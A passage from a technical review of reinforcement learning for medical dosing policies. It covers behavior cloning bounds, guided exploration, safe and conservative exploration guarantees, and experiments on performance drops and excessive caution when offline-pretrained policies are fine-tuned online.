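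Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games, where mistakes are harmless. On a ward, the clone would have to put patients into states that doctors would have avoided, so that the doctors could show it how to recover. DAgger can let the expert choose some of the actions during data collection, which is safer, but then the data contain fewer of the clone's own mistakes. A simulator avoids this trade-off if it is accurate in those unusual states, but they are the states with the least data.

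*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives sharper bounds. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The expert and the clone pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The loss is at most that chance multiplied by R, the range of the total reward. In the example above, the chance is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 and R is 20, so the loss is again at most 4 points.

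The improvement comes from the cross-entropy loss that engineers already use for cloning. Foster and colleagues prove that training with it reduces the chance of any disagreement at a rate that doesn't depend on T, provided that the policy uses the same weights at every step. With probability 1 − δ:

loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded patients and |Π| is the number of policies that cloning could have produced. If every decision earns a reward, R grows with T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². In the sepsis problem the only reward comes at the end, so the bound doesn't grow with the length of the stay.

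The bound is still too weak to reassure a hospital. With 750 patient types and 25 doses, there are 25⁷⁵⁰ possible policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 2,414. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, R is 1. For 17,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the bound on the loss is 1.14, which is useless because a survival rate can't fall by more than 1. Bringing the bound down to five percentage points would take about 390,000 patients. Real clones probably do much better, since similar patients need similar doses and a network can exploit that, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

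The assumption that the expert is consistent also fails for doctors, because two doctors may treat the same state differently. For inconsistent experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss can shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many patients instead of twice as many. If every decision earns a reward, the number of patients needed can again grow with T², and no imitation algorithm avoids this in the worst case.

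Their proofs also assume that some policy in the set matches the expert exactly, which fails if the doctors acted on information missing from the records. Under this assumption, and with shared weights, they show that asking the expert for more labels, as DAgger does, can't improve on ordinary cloning in the worst case. They caution that extra labels may still help when no policy in the set matches the expert, which is usually the case in medicine.

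### How many attempts a guide saves

A policy with no expert to copy may need so many attempts to find a reward that it never starts learning. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a combination lock. Only one action is right at each step, a wrong action can't be undone, and the only reward comes after a fully correct sequence. A program whose reward estimates all start at zero learns nothing from a failure, because the reward of zero matches its estimate, so it keeps choosing at random. With 5 actions at each step and 10 steps, it needs an average of 5¹⁰ attempts, or about 9.8 million, to get its first reward.

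The method adds a guide, a fixed policy such as a clone. At first the guide takes nine steps and the learner tries only the tenth. Once the learner masters that step, the guide takes eight steps and the learner takes the last two, and so on until the learner takes all ten. If the guide is always right, the learner needs five random tries on average to find the right action at each step, or about 50 attempts in all.

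A worse guide reaches the later steps less often. If it is right 80% of the time, it completes nine steps in 13% of attempts, and the average total rises to about 166. At 50%, the total is about 5,100. At 20%, the guide is no better than chance, and the total is about 12 million.

Uchendu and colleagues state the condition in terms of coverage, meaning that the best policy must reach each state at most C times as often as the guide does. If C stays fixed, the number of attempts needed grows as a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially. But C can itself grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the lock, C is about 7.5 for the guide that is right 80% of the time and 512 for the one that is right half the time, and each extra step multiplies it again.

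The condition concerns only which states the guide reaches, so its actions in those states can be poor. Doctors who keep patients alive long enough for a better treatment to work are useful guides even if they never give that treatment.

Sepsis differs from the lock because most patients in the ICU-Sepsis simulator survive even random doses, so a random policy would see plenty of successes to learn from. The exponential figure also applies only to simple random exploration. Uchendu and colleagues note that methods such as Thompson sampling explore efficiently without a guide, but are hard to combine with neural networks because they need good estimates of uncertainty. The theorem also covers only the number of attempts, not the injuries they cause. Even with a perfect guide, about 40 of the 50 attempts at the lock end in a wrong action.

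### When past practice is no better than starting afresh

A guide's records are more useful if they include the best actions as well as the right states. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, measure this with a stricter version of C. For each step, state and dose, they divide how often the best policy reaches that state and gives that dose by how often the doctors do. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the best policy and the doctors reach some state equally often, but the best policy always gives early vasopressors there and the doctors do so only 10% of the time. Then C is at least 10. If the doctors never give them there, C is infinite.

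Let S be the number of states, A the number of doses, and x the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of patients needed is:

learning only from patients the doctors treat: T³SC / x²

exploring from scratch: T³SA / x²

Xie and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the smaller of these, even if it explores and knows the doctors' policy exactly. With 25 doses, the doctors' policy helps if C is below 25. At C = 5 it cuts the number of patients to a fifth, but at C = 50 an algorithm that ignores the doctors does as well as any other. The proof uses problems in which the doctors choose evenly among C doses, one of which is best. Knowing the doctors' policy rules out the other doses, but the algorithm still has to compare all C.

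These counts give every patient equal weight, whoever chose the doses, but a hospital would not, because the doctors' patients are already in its records, while exploration needs new ones. If the hospital has enough records, learning from them could therefore be the better choice even at C = 50, where it needs twice as many patients in total.

Combining the two approaches does help when the doctors' policy has good coverage only for the first h decisions. Xie and colleagues let that policy treat each patient up to that point and explore only afterwards, and then use the doctors' data to learn the earlier decisions. The number of patients needed is roughly:

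[ T²hSC + (T − h)³SAC² ] / x²

With 20 decisions, 25 doses, C = 2 and good coverage of the first 16 decisions, this is about a tenth of the number for exploring from scratch. If coverage stops after 10 decisions, it is about half. This suggests using the doctors' policy for the first days of a stay, which most records cover well, and exploring only where the records are sparse. But those later decisions are also where the least is known about which doses are dangerous.

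A hospital might instead start from a pretrained critic. In *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that, in the worst case, a critic that is nearly right about every action doesn't reduce the number of new episodes needed. The result applies when the hospital wants a policy more accurate than the critic. For example, if the critic can be wrong by 1 point on a 20-point scale, it can't reliably rank two doses whose values differ by half a point, and the hospital can only learn which is better from new patients. The same critic could still rule out a dose that is 10 points worse than the alternatives, which matters more for safety and is consistent with the theorem.

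Li and Zhang also give a condition under which the critic does reduce the number of episodes needed. Each of its estimates must be either exactly right or wrong by at least some fixed gap. Their algorithm can then determine where to rely on the critic and where to explore. The condition roughly fits a critic trained on records that cover some patients thoroughly and others not at all, but it would not hold strictly in a hospital, because a critic fitted to noisy outcomes is slightly wrong almost everywhere.

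### Learning how far to trust the labels

Records can also favour the wrong treatment. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a simpler setting, the contextual bandit, where each patient needs only one decision and the program sees only the result of the treatment it chose.

In the paper's example, treatment A scores 0.5, where lower is better. Treatment B's true score is 0.45, but the old data put it at 0.55. The program uses a method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which chooses the treatment that would be best if each were as good as the data plausibly allow. With on the order of 1,000 old examples, it doesn't try B until it has treated something like e¹⁰, or 22,000, patients. The proof leaves out constant factors, so these figures show only the scale. The delay is long because the old examples shrink UCB's allowance for uncertainty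 about B, which then grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients. UCB is designed to explore, and its over-caution here comes entirely from the old data. A program that ignored those data would discover B much sooner.

Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm, ARRoW-CB, that learns how much weight to give the old data. It trains several policies, each minimising a different mixture of the two sources:

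λ × (estimated cost on new patients) + (1 − λ) × (cost on the old examples)

The weight λ sets how much the policy relies on new patients rather than old examples, from 0 (old examples only) to 1 (new patients only). Before each decision, the algorithm picks the λ whose policies would have done best on the new patients so far. Its average loss is provably never much worse than that of learning from new patients alone, however misleading the old data are. The extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights it compares.

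ARRoW-CB was tested on 524 classification datasets, using eight weights and starting labels corrupted to varying degrees. When all the labels were correct, a policy trained only on them did best. When all were wrong, ignoring them did best, with ARRoW-CB slightly behind. When a quarter were wrong, ARRoW-CB beat every alternative. It also did well when some labels were replaced with the most common one, to imitate a lazy annotator. That kind of corruption is perhaps the closest to medicine, where a busy doctor may fall back on the usual dose.

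The method is harder to use with clinical records than this suggests. Its old examples show how good or bad each possible action would be, while a patient's record shows the outcome of only one dose. Using a doctor's choice in this form requires counting the chosen dose as right and all others as equally wrong. Detecting bad labels also takes random exploration. In the main experiments, 1.25% of decisions were random, and raising this to 10% reduced the harm from labels that were all wrong. In a hospital, the higher rate would mean choosing treatment at random for one patient in ten to test whether the doctors' choices are a reliable guide.

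### Guarantees that hold while the policy learns

The results above concern how good a policy becomes and how much data it needs, but none of them bounds the harm it does to patients while it learns. Other research limits that harm by requiring the algorithm to perform nearly as well as a known *baseline* policy throughout learning.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. If the baseline has an average reward of μ₀, they require that after every round t:

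total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀t

For the website, α is 0.1. In each round, Conservative UCB considers the option ordinary UCB would choose. It then assumes the lowest plausible value for every option other than the baseline and checks whether the total would still meet the requirement. If not, it uses the baseline. With high probability, the total meets the requirement in every round.

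Suppose standard care keeps 80% of patients alive and α is 0.05, so the floor is 76%. Each patient on standard care adds 0.04 to a budget for exploration. At first the algorithm must allow for the possibility that a new treatment saves nobody, so the first patient to receive it uses up 0.76. Nineteen patients must therefore receive standard care before one can try the new treatment. Once the data show that at least 60% survive with it, each further patient uses only 0.16, the amount that four patients on standard care add.

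This caution slows learning. In the worst case, building up a large budget before exploring freely multiplies the total loss (measured against always using the best treatment) by about 1/(αμ₀), or 25 in this example. Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount to the loss, and Wu and colleagues prove that some such addition is unavoidable. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021) finds the same pattern in a more complicated problem, where a stricter limit or a weaker baseline increases the loss without changing how fast it grows over time. In the simulations of *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), ordinary UCB broke the limit early, when it explored most. Algorithms that checked the limit at every step never broke it, but a version that checked only at set times sometimes did between checks.

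Supervised pretraining can supply the baseline, but the floor then depends on how well the clone performs. If doctors keep 80% of patients alive and the clone keeps 77% alive, an α of 0.05 sets the floor at 95% of the clone's rate, or about 73%.

The floor also applies to a running total, so a long safe period can offset a very bad one. After 1,000 patients on standard care, the requirement itself would allow 52 patients in a row to get a treatment that nobody survives. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by requiring the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode, here every patient. But the expected reward is still an average over the patients who might arrive. Suppose a policy treats 95% of patients exactly as the doctors do and lets everyone in the remaining 5% die. If survival was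 80% in both groups, overall survival falls to 76%, which just meets the floor. A hospital would need a separate floor for each group it wanted to protect, and small groups would take much longer to build up a budget.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the algorithm actually receives instead of their expected values, and gives health care as a case where this would be useful. For problems with a sequence of decisions, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that this limit cannot be guaranteed, because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck and an allowance for luck would have to grow over time.

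Sequences also make it harder to judge whether an action is safe, because, as Garcelon and colleagues point out, an action that looks harmless in one step can lead to a state from which even the baseline can't recover. Their algorithm therefore makes a cautious estimate of a whole policy's value before using it, and falls back on the baseline if the estimate is too low. Their main analysis assumes that any policy can eventually get from any state to any other, but a patient who dies can't return to an earlier state. Their version for separate episodes suits medicine better because each patient is a new start. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses data produced by other policies to estimate a policy's performance and decide whether it is safe to use. In medicine, such estimates often rest on very few patients.

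Safe policy improvement applies the same idea to old records, before the policy treats anyone. The best-known method, SPIBB, comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). It counts how often each dose appears in each state. If the count is above a threshold N, the new policy may change the probability of giving that dose. Otherwise, it copies the doctors' probability. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxes this threshold by allowing small changes to doses with little data, which makes the method less over-cautious.

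The proof requires an enormous N. *More for Less* (2023), which looks for stronger guarantees, gives the formula for SPIBB:

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log( 2SA2^S / δ )

Here V is the largest possible value, ζ is the permitted loss, γ is the discount factor and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For the sepsis problem, with V = 1, a permitted loss of five percentage points, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, N is about 68 billion records for each combination of state and dose. The 17,000 patients behind the ICU-Sepsis simulator supply at most 16 records per combination on average. Researchers therefore choose N by tuning. A threshold of 50 records would still stop the policy from experimenting with doses that doctors hardly ever give, but the proof would no longer apply.

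## Experiments on standard control tasks: early drops in performance and excessive caution

Most of what researchers know about the period just after pretraining comes from experiments on simulated robots, where a bad policy harms no one and they can let it fail and try again. The methods they test usually don't guarantee that a policy will perform at least as well as a baseline. Some pretrained policies get worse as soon as they start learning online, and others are so cautious that they hardly improve.

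### How the experiments work

Many experiments use D4RL, a public collection of simulated tasks that come with recorded attempts. In the locomotion tasks, a robot such as a one-legged hopper earns reward for moving forward. In other tasks, a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, a robot arm operates kitchen appliances, or a robotic hand turns a pen or opens a door. The quality of the attempts varies. Some locomotion attempts come from a random policy, some from a half-trained one, and some partly from an expert.

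Researchers first train a policy on the records alone. They then let it act and learn for another 100,000 to 500,000 steps (one action each) and plot its score from the first of these steps. Locomotion scores usually run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and most other tasks use a success rate. Because luck affects each run, researchers average several runs that differ only in their random numbers.

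Cho and colleagues measure early drops and excessive caution separately. The early drop is the success rate at the start of online learning minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps. Final performance is the average success rate over the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps. The second measure is needed because a policy that never changed would have no early drop but would never improve.

Nearly all of these experiments start from offline reinforcement learning. The main exception is *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025), where 21 of the 63 experiments start from cloned policies. Offline reinforcement learning produces a policy and a critic, but cloning produces only a policy, so results that depend on a badly trained offline critic may not apply to a supervised start.

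### Why a good policy can get worse

An offline critic can rank actions correctly and still give them values that are far too low. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method, adds a penalty to the critic's usual training error:

L_CQL = L_TD + α [ average Q(s, a) for the policy's actions − average Q(s, a) for the recorded actions ]

Here L_TD is the usual error and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the estimates for actions the policy would choose and raises them for recorded actions. This stops the critic from overrating unsupported actions, but it can push the estimates for good actions well below their true values.

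Suppose that in some state the standard dose keeps 80% of patients alive and an unusual dose keeps 55% alive. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the doses' true values are +60 and +10. Suppose the penalty has pushed the critic's estimates down to −20 and −50. The standard dose still ranks higher, so the pretrained policy chooses it. During online training, the policy tries the unusual dose on a few patients, and the critic's estimate for that dose rises to about +10. If its estimate for the standard dose is still −20, the policy shifts towards the unusual dose, even though it is the worse treatment.

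In 2023 Nakamoto and colleagues proposed a remedy called Cal-QL, which limits how far the penalty can lower an estimate. As Cho and colleagues describe it, Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) in the first average with:

max( Q(s, a), V(s) )

where V(s) is the average total reward that followed state s in the records. The penalty stops lowering an estimate once it falls to the level that the recorded behaviour achieved. If the doctors' patients in the example averaged +60, the penalty would not push either dose below +60. Trying the unusual dose would then lower its estimate towards +10, and the policy would keep giving the standard one.

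Cal-QL helps in some tasks. Cho and colleagues reduced the early collapse in two maze tasks by varying the strength of its penalty, but this didn't work consistently in other tasks. They also tried changing the learning rates, network size, amount of data in each update and length of pretraining, but none of these reliably prevented a collapse.

They also did not find a dependable warning sign. They measured how often the critic preferred a new action that the fully trained critic would later reject, how large its misjudgements were, and how quickly its estimates changed. Performance sometimes collapsed without a clear rise in these measures, which also rose at times without a collapse. A hospital that monitored only the critic could therefore miss the start of a decline.

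Li and colleagues did find a link between failures and the critic. In a task where the pretrained policy performed much worse than its recorded data, they continued training without that data. The critic's error on the recorded data rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its estimates diverged. In a task where the policy performed better than its recorded data, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge. Continuing to train on the recorded data kept the critic stable in both tasks. The two groups' findings are compatible because a critic can contribute to a collapse without giving a reliable signal beforehand.

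### How often learning online does harm, and for how long

Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) found that fine-tuning made most policies worse in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*. They let a program learn 12 tasks from scratch and used its past attempts as the records for offline reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned the resulting policies for 400,000 or 450,000 steps, testing two ways of preparing the records and three methods of fine-tuning.

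One method, IQL, learns values only from actions in its data. Another, PEX, freezes the offline policy, adds a new one with random weights, and takes whichever policy's action the critic rates higher. The average score fell in about 40 of the 48 comparisons for these two methods. Cal-QL did better, with a rise in 12 of 24, but often from a low starting score. A score of 100 matches ordinary online learning after 1.5 million steps. Cal-QL's score rose from 18.9 to 80.5 with a four-legged robot but fell from 114.8 to 41.2 in one kitchen task.

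PEX kept the old policy unchanged as a fallback, but its scores still fell in every task outside the kitchen environment. If a faulty critic decides when to use the fallback, it can choose the wrong policy. A hospital would therefore need a rule for returning to the old policy that doesn't depend on the critic, such as a limit on a patient's blood pressure.

Part of the decline was temporary. When Su and colleagues extended IQL fine-tuning to a million steps in the hopper task, performance dropped sharply, then recovered and ended above its starting level. Earlier studies that reported improvements had often run for a million steps. A researcher who looked only at the end of such a run would see a success, but in medicine, the patients treated during the drop would not have benefited from the later improvement.

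The reward also affects how well fine-tuning works. In one kitchen task, Su and colleagues first rewarded the program only at the moment it completed part of the task, and Cal-QL's score fell by 64% with one set of records and 82% with the other. They then rewarded it at every step for all the parts completed so far. The score fell by 42% with the first set and rose by 10% with the second, although both policies started from lower scores than before. The sepsis problem has an even less informative reward, which comes only once, at the end.

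These results come from offline reinforcement learning on a learner's own mixed record of successes and failures. Clinicians' records should be more consistent, which may help. In the hopper task, Su and colleagues compared two sets of records with nearly the same average score. Cal-QL's offline policy scored 54 when trained on mostly poor attempts with a few exceptional ones that raised the average, and 103 when trained on attempts that were mostly close to average.

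*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long a drop in performance lasts. It introduces HiP3, a method that prepares several policies by offline reinforcement learning and chooses among them online. The recovery data come from 24 runs, three for each combination of robot (two), record quality (two levels), and task (unchanged or altered). The median time to return to the starting score was 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and all recovered within 38,000. The hopper, which falls over easily, took about twice as long to recover as the other robot.

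If each patient needed ten decisions, 12,000 steps would correspond to 1,200 patients and 38,000 steps to 3,800. If survival fell steadily from 80% to 70% over the first 600 patients and rose steadily back to 80% over the next 600, the average loss would be five percentage points, or 60 extra deaths among the 1,200 patients.

This conversion only illustrates the scale. A robot's step lasts a fraction of a second and one attempt can last 1,000 steps, so counting each attempt as a patient would turn 12,000 steps into as few as 12 patients. But these robots get a reward at every step, while a sepsis policy would get each result only after 90 days. Patients also differ from one another much more than repeated attempts by the same robot do, which slows learning. Recovery here means the first test at which the score returns to its starting level, and the score could fall again afterwards.

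The HiP3 work recommends keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates when safety matters. Its own method still had an early drop in performance, which averaged 7.9 on unchanged tasks, compared with 3.4 for Cal-QL. On altered tasks the drops were close, at 12.7 for HiP3 and 13.4 for Cal-QL.

### Whether to rely on the policy or the records

A method that works well in one robot task can fail in another. Li and colleagues explain this by comparing the average score of the pretrained policy with that of the recorded attempts. If the policy is clearly better, they argue, online learning should protect it. It can do this by running the policy for 5,000 steps before any update, or by keeping the offline method's conservative terms. If the recorded attempts are clearly better, learning should continue to use them, for example as half of every training batch. If the two are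 about equal, either approach should work.

They tested this account in 63 experiments, using 21 combinations of task and records with three kinds of pretraining each. The predictions were right in 45 experiments and the opposite of what happened in only three. Always predicting the most common result would have been right in 27. The predictions were right in 19 of the 23 experiments where the records were clearly better and 24 of the 32 where the policy was clearly better. They were right in only two of the eight close cases, although most of the differences there were small.

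Of the 21 cloned policies, 11 scored clearly below the recorded attempts they had learned from, five scored above them, and five were about equal. For each of the two offline methods, only six of 21 policies scored below the recorded attempts. The clones' worst failures came from small sets of demonstrations in which every attempt had succeeded. The clone trained on 82 attempts at opening the door never opened it, and the clone trained on 846 attempts at turning the pen succeeded 59% of the time.

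These failures fit the theory of compounding errors, since a robotic hand that slips slightly can reach a position that no demonstration covers. Hospitals have many more records than these tasks have demonstrations, and a patient may tolerate a slightly wrong dose better than a robotic hand tolerates a slip. But a policy cloned from doctors' records also lacks some of what the doctors knew, so it may well perform worse than they did. On this account, it is usually better to keep training on the doctors' records during online refinement after a supervised start.

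This advice is harder to apply in medicine because it requires knowing how good the pretrained policy is. Researchers can run a policy on a robot and count its successes, but a hospital would have to treat patients with it or rely on estimates from old data. When Li and colleagues used the critic's estimates to decide between the policy and the records, their predictions were right in only 51% of experiments and the opposite of the truth in 30%, compared with 71% and 5% when they used actual scores.

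In 13 of the 23 experiments where the records were better than the policy, a network that started with random weights and trained on both old and new data did better than one that kept its pretrained weights. Pretraining had apparently left the network less able to learn. But resetting the weights brings back the random start that supervised pretraining was supposed to avoid, so a hospital could only do this in a simulator or while another policy chose the patients' doses.

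### When a pretrained policy is too cautious

Some tasks have a safety cost as well as a reward, and the policy has to keep the total cost below a limit. A common way to train such a policy is to maximise:

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the training objective penalizes each unit of cost. It rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Chen and colleagues found that a policy pretrained with this kind of safety constraint can learn more slowly than one that starts from scratch.

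The clearest example is BallCircle, in which a ball earns reward for moving quickly around a circle and incurs a cost for leaving a permitted zone. The cost limit was 20. The policy trained offline earned a reward of 166 with a cost of 11. After 100 updates, each based on three new attempts, direct fine-tuning had reduced the reward to 55 and the cost to zero, while a policy trained from scratch had reached a reward of 171 with a cost of 89. After 500 updates, the pretrained policy had a reward of 177 and a cost of 18.5, but the policy trained from scratch was better on both, at 242 and 10.9.

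The pretrained policy was therefore too cautious, but it avoided a period in which the other policy exceeded the limit more than fourfold. If each attempt were a patient, those first 100 updates would involve 300 people, and many hospitals would accept slower learning to avoid exposing them to that risk.

Learning is slow partly because of how the critic estimates cost. Offline training deliberately gives a high estimated cost to actions the data doesn't support, while most recorded actions have zero cost and get a very low estimate. The policy therefore stays among the recorded actions, even when an unfamiliar one would earn more reward and stay within the cost limit.

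The other cause is a poor starting value for λ. In BallCircle, one offline method ended with a λ of about 1,500, but online learning needed about 0.65. At 1,500, avoiding one unit of cost is worth more than twice the total reward of the best policy in that task. Starting at zero causes the opposite problem, because the policy at first isn't penalized for cost and far exceeds the limit.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Marvel, addresses both causes. Before online learning, it refits the reward and cost critics to the frozen policy, as described earlier, without the offline penalties. The team then compared the critics' ranking of actions with the rewards and costs that followed. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For states and actions from the BallCircle records, the correlation rose from −0.39 to 0.83 for reward and from 0.17 to 0.83 for cost. For randomly chosen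 states and actions, where exploration is most dangerous, it reached only 0.57 for reward and 0.36 for cost. In another task, the reward critic's ranking of random actions was still no better than chance.

During online learning, Marvel sets λ with a PID controller, a standard engineering device for keeping a quantity near a target:

λ = max( 0, K_p × smoothed excess cost + accumulated excess + K_d × recent rise in cost )

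The first term responds to how far the cost is above the limit, the second to how long it has been there, and the third to how fast it is rising. K_p and K_d set the strength of the response. Marvel raises K_p when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below, which reduces overcorrection.

In BallCircle, Marvel reached a reward of 580 and a cost of 19.2 after 100 updates, and 604 and 19.8 after 500. In CarRun, where the offline policy exceeded the cost limit, Marvel cut the cost from 72 to 17 and kept almost all of the reward. In BallRun, however, the policy trained from scratch ended with slightly more reward at a similar cost. Marvel needed both the controller and the refitted critics, since the policy improved no faster with the controller alone than with direct fine-tuning, and the cost took much longer to fall with the refitted critics alone.

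A final cost of 19.8 is just below the limit of 20, and since it is an average, some attempts probably exceeded the limit. Marvel's cost could also jump at the start of fine-tuning before the controller brought it down. A doctor would be uncomfortable with a method that operates this close to a safety limit, unless the limit already included a wide margin.

Direct fine-tuning was not always cautious. A fifth of the way through training, its cost exceeded the limit in four of the six main tasks. In HalfCheetah, a locomotion task, the cost was 180.5, about nine times the limit. Pretraining with a safety constraint therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour once fine-tuning begins to change the policy.

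All of these policies came from offline safe reinforcement learning. Behavior cloning doesn't train a cost critic, so the first cause of over-caution, a pessimistic cost critic, does not directly apply to a cloned policy. The second cause could apply, because cloning doesn't supply a starting value for λ and someone still has to choose one.

Slow learning also occurs without a safety limit. In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained policies with networks that started from random weights but could use the same records during online learning. The random start was ahead from the beginning with one offline method and overtook the pretrained policy later with another. The records were useful in both cases, so the problem lay in what offline training had done to the networks. The researchers attribute it mainly to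 inaccurate critics.

They add a second critic. The pretrained policy first acts without changing, and the new critic learns from both these attempts and the old records. Its training objective rewards it for having weights that fit the new data well after a small update on the old data. The policy then improves according to a weighted average of the two critics:

(1 − κ) Q_offline + κ Q_new

Here κ sets how much weight the new critic gets. The new critic needs its own training first because adding one with random weights had often disrupted the policy early on. Across nine locomotion tasks, the average final score was about 84 without the second critic and 104 with it, and the average improvement over all tasks tested was 30%. The largest gain was for a walking robot with records from a random policy, whose score rose from 0.1 to 88. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the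 method prevents harm early on.

Caution helps when the new situation resembles the training data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compared optimistic policies, which favoured high predicted reward, with cautious ones, which favoured predictions with little uncertainty. When the task stayed the same, the cautious policies averaged 86 after fine-tuning and the optimistic ones 57. When the researchers changed gravity, friction, noise and the reward, the cautious policies averaged 34 and the optimistic ones 68. A cautious policy might likewise do well in the hospital that supplied its records but adapt poorly to one with different patients.

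HiP3 prepares 100 policies offline rather than choosing one level of caution in advance. It tests each policy in the new task, keeps the best five, and then picks one of them for each state. On altered tasks it averaged 77, compared with 59 for the next best method in the main comparison. The initial tests take up to 500 steps per policy, or 50,000 in total, and are not included in the paper's 100,000 steps of online learning. If each patient required ten decisions, 50,000 steps would mean 5,000 patients. Ranking the policies from old data instead required no testing in the new task and, on four altered tasks, lowered the average score only from 82 to 78. In medicine, ranking from old data would be much easier to justify, provided the estimates were good enough.

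### What early stability costs later

Measures that prevent an early drop often reduce later improvement, and researchers have found the same trade-off with simulated patients. Li and colleagues measured both effects in the 32 experiments where the pretrained policy was better than its records. The table shows the average worst drop in the first 50,000 steps and the average largest gain over the starting score within 500,000 steps. A score of 1 is roughly expert level.

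| What online learning starts with or keeps | Worst early drop | Largest later gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights only | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained weights, with 5,000 steps before any update | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Pretrained weights and old data | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Pretrained weights and conservative terms | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Pretrained weights, old data and conservative terms | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Old data and random weights | 0.62 | 0.40 |

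Keeping the old data and the conservative terms reduced the early drop by about four-fifths and the later gain by more than a third. This is usually a bad trade-off for robots, where only the final score matters, but it may be a good one for patients, since those treated early bear the drop and only later patients benefit from the gain. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between tasks. Also, 27 of the 32 experiments started from offline reinforcement learning, so there is less evidence about the trade-off for clones.

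Cho and colleagues started with policies pretrained with CQL and tested the effects of its conservative penalty and the old data separately. They first continued training without the old data and compared keeping the penalty with removing it. Removing it gave equal or better final performance in all four tasks. They then compared training with and without the old data. Without it, performance often dropped sharply at the start. The main exception was the door-opening task, where the pretrained policy succeeded so rarely that its performance could not fall much.

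Losing the old data could be a practical problem in medicine. A company that installs a policy in a new hospital may not have permission to bring the patient records the policy was trained on. The hospital would then have the pretrained networks but no old data to stabilise them.

Cho and colleagues designed their method, ANCHOR, for this situation. It uses the KL penalty described earlier, which fades to zero, to hold the policy near its starting point for a while, and it reduces or removes CQL's penalty on the critic. Across six tasks, with no method using old data, ANCHOR's average success rate after 400,000 steps was 96%, compared with 69% for Cal-QL and 62% for CQL. Cal-QL's extra caution lowered its success rate only a little in the mazes, where it reached 97% and 90%, compared with 97% and 96% for ANCHOR. The effect was much larger in the two kitchen tasks, where Cal-QL reached 70%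 and 45%, compared with 100% and 81% for ANCHOR.

Cho and colleagues tested the schedule in three tasks. With no KL penalty, performance collapsed early in all three. With a penalty that never faded, final performance suffered in two of them, where the pretrained policy had not been very good. They also derive a limit on the total loss compared with always using the best policy:

total loss ≤ T₁Δ + C Σ √δ_t + loss after the penalty ends

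T₁ is the number of rounds with the penalty, Δ is the gap between the best policy and the pretrained one, δ_t is how far the policy can move in round t, measured by KL divergence, and C depends on the problem. Suppose each round is one patient, the best policy would keep 85% of patients alive, and the pretrained policy keeps 80% alive. Holding the policy near its start for 1,000 patients could then lead to up to 50 extra deaths from the first term alone. If the pretrained policy kept 84% alive, that number would fall to 10. A better pretrained policy therefore justifies a longer period of caution, but a hospital doesn't know Δ because it doesn't know how good the best policy is.

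The formula also assumes that a small change in the policy causes a proportionally small change in the states it reaches. This is reasonable for slight adjustments to a common dose, but it fails if a rare dose can stop a patient's heart, because even a small increase in the probability of giving that dose could have severe effects.

ANCHOR preserves useful behaviour from pretraining, so it helps little when pretraining produces none. When Cho and colleagues started from policies that succeeded less often, the KL penalty made less difference. In a larger maze, where finding the goal took more exploration, ANCHOR ended below its starting level even though the penalty lasted throughout online learning. Keeping the penalty fixed and restoring the full conservative term did not significantly improve the final result.

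The settings also needed tuning. For each of the six main tasks, Cho and colleagues tried 18 combinations of starting penalty, schedule and remaining conservatism, and chose the one that performed best. Researchers can rerun a robot experiment with different settings, but a hospital would have to choose them before treating anyone, or find them in a simulator and hope that they suit real patients.

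## Experiments on simulated patients

Patient simulators are closer to medicine than robot tasks are. In a simulator, researchers can let a policy learn from scratch and count every dangerous episode along the way without harming anyone. They could therefore measure directly how much supervised pretraining protects patients, but few studies have done so.

### What a simulator can and cannot show

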